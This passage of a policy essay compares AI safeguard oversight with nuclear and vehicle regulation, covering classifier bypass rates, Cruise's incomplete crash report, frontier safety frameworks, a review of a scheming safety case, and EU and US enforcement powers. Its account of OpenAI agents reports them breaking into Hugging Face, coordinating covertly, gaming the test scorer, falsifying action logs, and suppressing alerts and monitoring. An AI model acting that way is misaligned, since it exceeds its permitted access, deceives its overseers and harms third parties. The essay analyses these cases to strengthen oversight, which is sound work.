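| Harmless requests redirected | 99,900 | 14,901 | 14,940 |
| Dangerous requests redirected | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Dangerous requests newly let through | – | 1 | 40 |

Users would be equally pleased with either replacement. The two differ in the last row, for which Anthropic published no figure. The company said it had checked that the new classifier would "generally" still catch harmful requests and biology research that could be used for good or harm.

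An outsider could try to measure how often a filter misses dangerous requests. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, a tester would have to send about 300 and see it catch every one. Biologists would have to write the requests, and the tester would need Anthropic's cooperation, because its monitoring is meant to catch people who send them. The result might also soon be out of date. Less than four weeks after the biology change, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the release of Fable 5.1, with safeguards that Anthropic said it had improved.

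Complaints also push a developer to loosen its safeguards. Many users complained about false alarms, but someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to report it. Likewise, a reactor's owner contests a safety rating only when it is too severe.

### Why a filter is unlike a pump

Engineers can estimate how often diesel generators will fail to start, because next year's rate will probably be similar to this year's. A filter has no comparable rate, because its failures depend on who is testing it. Suppose it misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests at random. Someone who makes 400 independent attempts has about a 1 in 3 chance of getting at least one through. If that attempt reveals a method that works every time, the filter's failure rate for this person rises to 100 per cent until the developer finds out.

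Attackers also adapt. Unlike the earthquake that Tricastin's owner had to plan for, they search for the weakest point in the safeguards and share what they find. Anthropic allowed for this in one internal test by giving an automated attacker up to 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task and letting it go back and start again when blocked. Such a test is more informative than a count of single requests, but it covers only the attacks that this attacker can devise.

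In the two-pump example, 5 in every 100 failures had a cause that disabled both pumps. But every copy of Fable 5 uses the same classifiers, so a flaw in them affects every copy, and adding more copies gives no redundancy. The layers of safeguards do provide some redundancy if they fail for different reasons. Shared software also lets a developer repair every copy at once, whereas the Washington Metro had to rebuild the axles of 748 cars.

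A reactor's licence defines what a pump must be able to do, so staff can say when it is inoperable. AI safeguards have no agreed test of this kind. Anthropic acknowledged in June that developers had no common standard for ranking bypasses and that governments had none for deciding when to act. It has since drafted a ranking standard for cybersecurity with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft rates each bypass from 0 to 4 according to how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it.

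The draft rates a bypass by how much more it helps an attacker than other tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a bypass that lets a model find the software flaw Log4Shell. The bypass would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it. This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but it means a safeguard's rating can improve without anybody repairing it. The scale also rates each bypass separately and doesn't specify how many bypasses, or how serious a combination, would make the whole safeguard inoperable.

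### What only the developer can see

Users notice redirections and false alarms, and outside researchers sometimes find a bypass. Most other signs of a weakening safeguard are in the developer's records. Only the developer can see:

- how often its classifiers miss dangerous requests in its own tests
- whether attempts to get past them are rising, or coming from linked accounts
- what changed in the latest version, and which tests got worse
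- whether the classifiers and logs are running on every service that uses the model

Outsiders can learn only part of what they need to know about a system's safeguards from published documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examined how far outsiders could verify what the system card reported, but did not test the models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that companies building on these models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently provide. For instance, a robot maker that uses an AI model to write its code has to argue that its robots are safe without having a safety case for that model.

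Even the developer sees only what its monitoring records. In a September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) described cases involving its other models and said it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Working safeguards may well explain this, but a failure of monitoring would produce the same result. For example, until April 2026, Anthropic's logs held no flagged biology requests from its contractor platforms because the logging was off.

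## How far can a regulator rely on what AI developers report?

Even a company with complete records may not report what they show. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had a full record of a serious accident in October 2023 but left the worst part out of its report to a federal regulator.

### Cruise, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching more than 7 miles an hour, before its final stop.

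A protective function caused the car's second movement. After a collision, the software either made an emergency stop or pulled over to the roadside, depending on how severe the collision seemed. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg just before the impact. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, rated the collision as less severe and pulled over. The car had more than one way to stop, as a reactor does with hot and cold shutdown, and using the wrong one may have added to her injuries.

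The same filing contains a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash, including some who were about to brief officials. Those giving the briefings planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and then answer questions, so they didn't bring it up themselves. In three meetings, internet trouble probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and they made sure that officials heard about the Nissan's role in it.

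The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, gave a different account. According to its *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed DMV staff a video that ended when the car first stopped, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had shown them.

There is less room for dispute about Cruise's written report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's left out the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the report then or in a follow-up ten days after the crash.

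On 24 October the California DMV ordered Cruise to stop all commercial driverless operation immediately. It said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the order applied in the meantime. The *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* set no end date and allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver on board. Cruise then paused all its driving nationwide.

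By then Cruise had run cars with the faulty software for three weeks after the accident. The DMV received the full video on 13 October, halfway through that period, so the omission explains only about half of the delay.

The DMV was right to treat Cruise's omission as a safety matter in itself, because the omission gave the agency less reason to believe the company's account of its safety record. By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, which would make the same accident unlikely to recur within a few weeks. The NRC had reasoned similarly at Peach Bottom, where it halted two reactors because it no longer trusted the people running them.

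Cruise repaired its collision detection software fairly quickly. It recalled the software in November, affecting 950 driverless systems according to NHTSA, and NHTSA closed the investigation it had opened on 16 October. But the repair could not restore the DMV's confidence in what Cruise reported.

The following year, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The same year, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under its agreement with prosecutors, Cruise paid another $500,000 and must report to them every year for three years. They can revive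 the charge if it breaks the agreement.

Ten months before that admission, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence so far did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. Cruise said this finding applied to the spoken briefings, and the criminal charge concerned the written report, so the two don't directly conflict. But Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 Cruise employees and contractors and no regulators. An investigation commissioned by a company can be thorough and still describe the company's conduct more favorably than the company itself later does in court.

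The fines came to $2 million, which probably mattered far less to Cruise than losing its permit. The DMV treated the dragging itself as a ground for suspension, so a full report on 3 October might have halted the cars sooner. The NRC already offers leniency to reactor owners that come forward. In a case like Cruise's, leniency could mean a shorter halt or a quicker review before restart.

### Safety frameworks

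Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. A framework could be very useful to a regulator if it specified what the company would do when a safeguard proved inadequate.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion:

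| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risk (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, which companies could improve without a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry loosen its standards together.

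Many of the commitments are also hard to check. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and they don't make clear who makes the final decision. A reactor licence, by contrast, sets repair deadlines in hours and days, so an inspector can check compliance mostly by measuring how long a repair has taken.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than it promises in its framework. One of the evaluators, Siméon Campos, was also lead author on the paper the benchmark came from, so the evaluators were partly applying their own standard. The 54 per cent score is more informative because it counts only commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

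In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined a single framework, which OpenAI published that April. They compared the risks it covers with a list of 24 types of AI risk and classified its provisions by strength, from those that demand an action, to those that request or encourage it, to those that only allow it.

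OpenAI's framework prioritized testing for three dangers: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Coggins and colleagues concluded that the framework requested these tests without requiring any of them. The company's chief executive, or a designee, appointed the group that advised on safeguards, and could reject its advice or decide without it. A board committee was to oversee those decisions.

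Coggins and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the framework encouraged OpenAI to release models with a "medium" ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" labels because they played no part in its decisions, which is closer to allowing such releases than encouraging them. No voluntary policy could do well on their scale, since a company can rewrite its own rules, whereas a reactor licence is enforceable by the NRC.

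A regulator should take the finding about the chief executive most seriously. If one person can set aside the safety advice, the regulator can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI would stop when its advisers recommended it.

### Test results and the arguments built on them

System cards contain more evidence than frameworks because they report tests of a particular model, but it is less clear how long the results stay valid. According to the card for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below the warning level for a dangerous ability, Google assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't have that ability either. US reactor rules also presume that equipment works between tests, but AI developers, unlike reactor operators, are trying to make their systems more powerful in the meantime.

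A safety case goes further than a system card by arguing from test results to a conclusion about safety. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the danger of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
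2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough of at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining the safety case. Each reviewer first read it alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then worked out how the model might cause harm, searched every step of the argument for doubts that could defeat it, and built counter-arguments against the most important ones.

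The first step looked doubtful because people have caused enormous damage without stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one change got past ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do great harm.

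The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so neither shows that a scheming model could get a harmful change approved. But they undermine Google DeepMind's premise that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm.

On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

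The safety case also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. It covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The scope matters because a model that can reach more people and systems needs stronger evidence that it is safe.

The reviewers' most important argument for a regulator is that product tests alone can't justify deploying an AI system that could cause severe harm. Tests show how a model behaved on certain tasks at a certain time. A regulator also needs evidence about the company's processes and organisation, such as how it finds hazards, controls changes and handles warnings. Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require both kinds of evidence.

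Anthropic's biology classifiers could have passed every laboratory test and still provided no protection on the contractor platforms where they weren't running. A regulator could have found that gap only by asking how the company checked that its safeguards were running on every platform.

The review has its own limits. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, which may have been too strict. They also praised its clear structure and the company's decision to publish it, which made the review possible.

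### The break-in that OpenAI missed

Cruise knew more than it reported, but in July 2026 OpenAI didn't know what its AI agents were doing. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage.

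The attack had peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems set off its security alarm on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to the attack on 20 July. If a regulator had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked anyone, OpenAI could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

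The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, in OpenAI's own systems.

Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the tests resumed after repairs. Similarly, one department at the Washington Metro knew that wheels were moving on their axles, but senior managers did not.

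In its first announcement, which it called preliminary, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack. OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't say that this discovery came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. It also didn't mention the warning signs from May. It described the models as trying to obtain the solutions to their test.

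### What METR found, and what it could not examine

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's full report.

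METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the incident was much larger than people had believed.

METR also corrected the first account of why the agents attacked. They could already generate the test's answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Some researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained small falsified entries.

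What a regulator should ask for depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they had only been trying to get the answers, protecting the answers better would solve much of the problem. But agents that try to fool the scorer may also tamper with the logs that the developer, and therefore the regulator, relies on. A regulator would need to know whether the developer keeps copies of those logs that its models can't access.

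METR's access was good in some respects and narrow in others:

| METR could examine | METR could not examine |
|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted | Earlier misbehaviour during training, which began in May |
| About 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July | The break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
| Explanations from nine OpenAI researchers | The main model itself, which OpenAI had locked away |
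| Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs were adequate |

The last exclusion matters most to regulators of AI products. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* from OpenAI concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have detected the incident. That may well be right, but METR did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

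METR also had far more material than three people could read, so it left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out, and found that the model tended to accept the agents' own view of what they had done.

OpenAI chose the dates that METR could study and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions other than what the report noted. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. It also admitted that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

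METR's conclusions still deserve considerable weight, because they contradicted part of OpenAI's first account and METR disclosed these pressures. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. When METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied most of the missing data.

### Why regulators still need developers' reports

Outsiders often need a developer's help to interpret its records. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had put the datasets together, and at first it misunderstood a term that the agents used constantly.

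Developers can also act much faster than outside investigators. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models about a day after its alarm went off, and METR didn't agree terms until nine days after that. Only the developer is likely to stop an incident while it is happening, though an outside investigation can correct the account of it.

Developers have good reason to keep some evidence confidential, since users' conversations are private and a detailed description of a weak safeguard could help attackers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer that withholds evidence should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and let trusted reviewers see it where possible. A regulator could then at least tell how much of a safety case depends on material the public can't check.

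Developers sometimes publish facts that damage them. Anthropic disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms, and after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A regulator can usually give such admissions more weight than favourable claims, since a company has little reason to invent them. But an admission can leave things out, as OpenAI's first announcement did.

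### Outside audit

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers' own tests are not enough to ensure that a model is safe. A company that wants to release a model has more reason to test whether it is ready than to look for every way it could fail. Its testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused elderly person would use the model. Tests before release also miss harms that build up over months of use. Williams and Scurrell propose outside evaluation through automated simulations, attacks by expert testers, and monitoring after release.

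Aviation, medicines and financial auditing have been cited as industries that already require independent checks, but aviation's checks are less independent than this suggests. The FAA let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX. To judge whether a check is independent, a regulator has to look at who pays the auditors, who chooses their questions and who can change their report.

Companies have already given outsiders much deeper access. For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without human knowledge. Weeks later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were coordinating without the company's knowledge. METR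 had not predicted this particular attack, but its conclusion would have given a regulator good reason to ask how each company monitored its agents during tests.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, preferably with independent researchers. This would help, but a developer can log only what it notices. OpenAI would not have logged the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Regulators therefore also need reports from victims, users and other companies.

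A commenter on METR's report, which appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB has in transport accidents. This would have changed METR's list of questions most, because an investigator free to choose the questions would surely have asked whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

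Finding enough people to review documents looks manageable. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took one person about four months of full-time work. If 12 companies each published four safety cases a year, reviewing each one once would take 192 person-months, or 16 full-time reviewers. Investigating incidents is much more expensive, as METR's computing bill shows, and somebody other than the developer should pay for it.

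The supply of qualified people may be a tighter limit than cost. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI, for example, helped score the 12 frameworks and also helped review Google DeepMind's safety case. In a field this small, the same few people may both write the standards and judge companies against them, and their blind spots would carry over from one review to the next.

The other difficulty is that audits take time. The Google DeepMind review took three months, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 less than three months after Fable 5. An auditor working at that pace would finish about when the developer replaced the model. A company's procedures for testing models, switching on safeguards and escalating warnings probably change more slowly, so an auditor could examine those in depth and then check each new model more briefly.

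## Who can order a deployed AI system to stop?

A regulator can act on evidence that a safeguard is failing only if the law gives it the power to do so. The NRC can halt a reactor by enforcing the licence the plant needs to run. Few countries license AI models, so an authority that wants to stop one usually has to rely on product safety, consumer protection or internet law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents. Governments can still act quickly without such arrangements, as three did in January 2026.

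### Grok, January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the new year, users got it to turn photographs of women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images, which it posted publicly. X restricted the image tool to paying users on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, Malaysia on 11 January, and the Philippines followed within a week.

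Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding better safeguards. It found that the measures described in their replies relied mainly on users to report harmful images, which helps only after the harm is done. The regulator didn't need xAI's internal records to see that the safeguards were failing, because anyone could see the images. If a filter that blocks help with biological weapons failed, outsiders would probably have no such evidence.

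Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had added safeguards, and said it would keep monitoring the service. Indonesia followed on 1 February, accepting a letter from X listing the steps it was taking, on condition that the ministry could check them and block Grok again. Unlike ASN with the embankment at Tricastin, neither government published a test that Grok had to pass. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok after X announced its new limits, and most of their attempts still produced sexualised images. Users in Malaysia and Indonesia may have had different results, but a regulator that relies on a company's letter should run the same kind of test before lifting a block.

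The European Commission responded with an investigation instead of a block. It opened a formal case against X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### Duties to stop without an order

The EU's AI Act requires companies to act on their own initiative when they have reason to suspect certain problems with "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. Under Article 20, a provider (the company that supplies the system) must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. Under Article 26, a deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its work) must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to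 think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights.

These duties resemble a reactor's operating limits in that nobody has to wait for a regulator, but neither duty is in force yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU's first substantive amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the part of the Act containing both duties now applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Even then, the duties won't cover a general chatbot unless someone puts it to a high-risk use.

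### National authorities and the AI Office

National authorities have had powers under the Act since August 2026, and the European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure. An authority with "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it, and the company must cooperate. If the authority finds a breach, it gives the company at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. The ban counts as justified across the EU if no other authority objects within three months, or within 30 days for practices the Act prohibits.

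The 15 days run from the authority's order, not from when the safeguard failed, and the evaluation has no deadline. The authority also has to find a breach, and with the high-risk requirements postponed, there are few rules to breach apart from the outright bans and the duty to label AI content. The European Commission's *Article 82* would let an authority act against a high-risk system that follows every rule but is still dangerous, which the NRC found hard to do at Davis-Besse. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so authorities probably can't use this power until those rules apply.

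National authorities in the EU mostly have to ask the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to act against the best-known chatbots. Under the Commission's *Article 75*, the office alone supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for uses like critical infrastructure. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, including Grok on X. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

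The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach before it opens an investigation. *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists its powers during an investigation, including ordering a company to give access to its system, explain how it works and preserve its records. The Office can also appoint outside auditors and inspect premises, but only those in the EU, and the leading American developers do much of their work elsewhere. After sending the company its preliminary findings, the Office can order it to comply within a reasonable period. The Office also has the general powers of a market surveillance authority, which include withdrawing and recalling a product.

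The penalties may be too small to enforce a long halt. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that defies an order risks a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day, plus a fine that for most breaches can reach 3 per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' worth. A developer that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU would lose 25 per cent of its daily turnover by withdrawing its product. If it refused and paid the maximum daily penalty, it would still be better off by 20 per cent of daily turnover each day. After about 55 days, those gains would exceed the maximum fine. This leaves out running costs, further fines and damage to the company's reputation, but a regulator planning a halt of several months couldn't count on the penalties alone.

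### Recalling a model

The European Commission's broadest power is to request, under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing.

The Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a recall, which is far more drastic. The company could challenge a recall decision in the EU courts, where the Commission would have to show that the recall was proportionate, so the Commission would probably need at least as much evidence. The decision would stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspended it.

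The Commission has several ways to get that evidence. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documents, and *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely only on what providers say. People inside a company can report anonymously through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. Members of the public have a separate complaints form, but it doesn't cover the duties of model providers. A user who discovers a dangerous bypass therefore cannot formally complain about the model's developer, though the Commission can still act on a published report.

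So far the Commission has used these powers to ask questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes its first formal requests for information, sent in late August 2026. One set covered model safety and security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. By early December, the Commission had not announced any restriction, withdrawal or recall.

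A recall also doesn't apply to a model that was never on sale, such as the internal model behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

One part of the AI Act deals with safeguards that fail after release. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers a general image tool if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes. The safeguards must reliably prevent such images and correct misuse that the company observes or others report.

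Under the amending regulation's preamble, adequate safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The preamble lists refusal training, content filters and abuse detection as examples, and also calls for providers to correct reported bypasses. If Grok failed again as it did in January, the AI Office could treat the failed safeguard itself as the breach.

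The rule sets no deadline for fixing a bypass and no failure rate that would make a filter inadequate. It formally bans putting a system on the market, so a company might also argue that its safeguards were adequate on the day of release. That argument is weak because companies have a duty to correct reported misuse, and most such reports come after release. The larger limitation is that no equivalent rule covers filters for biological weapons or cyberattacks, though providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce those risks under more general duties. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories should also update the safety report they give the AI Office if something materially undermines their case that a model's risks are acceptable.

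### Reports to California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest AI models but gives no official the power to halt a model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

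A weakened safeguard usually isn't a reportable incident. The definition of a reportable incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk and injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The gap in Anthropic's biology filters on its contractor platforms would probably not have met the definition, since the company found no clearly concerning misuse.

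One provision of SB 53 could work like an operating limit, because it makes a large developer liable for a penalty if it breaks its own published framework. If the framework promised to withdraw a model whose safeguards had failed, the attorney general could enforce that promise in court. But most frameworks are vague about such decisions. The risk of a penalty also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less, and a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days.

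New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not include a power to order a deployed system to halt, and neither does SB 53. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Faster reports would still have some value, because another authority could act on them.

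The federal government has no general AI safety law to enforce. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Early access does not address a safeguard that fails after release. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5.

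### California v. OpenAI

A state can also ask a court to change what a company does. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

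IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that the testing is a public nuisance (a harm to a whole community) and that its dangers outweigh its social value. Neither claim is made directly under SB 53.

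California wants an injunction, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. Eighty violations would cost a defendant $200,000, although a court might count far more, such as one for each person a false statement reached. The injunction matters much more. It would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state's main demands concern how OpenAI develops and tests models, so a win would not necessarily take ChatGPT offline.

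Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A developer that sees its disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may disclose less next time, so if the court sets penalties, it should give OpenAI some credit for disclosing.

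According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has worked openly to understand and fix the problem. The fact that other developers have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate, but it does suggest that an injunction against OpenAI alone would leave much of the risk in place. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

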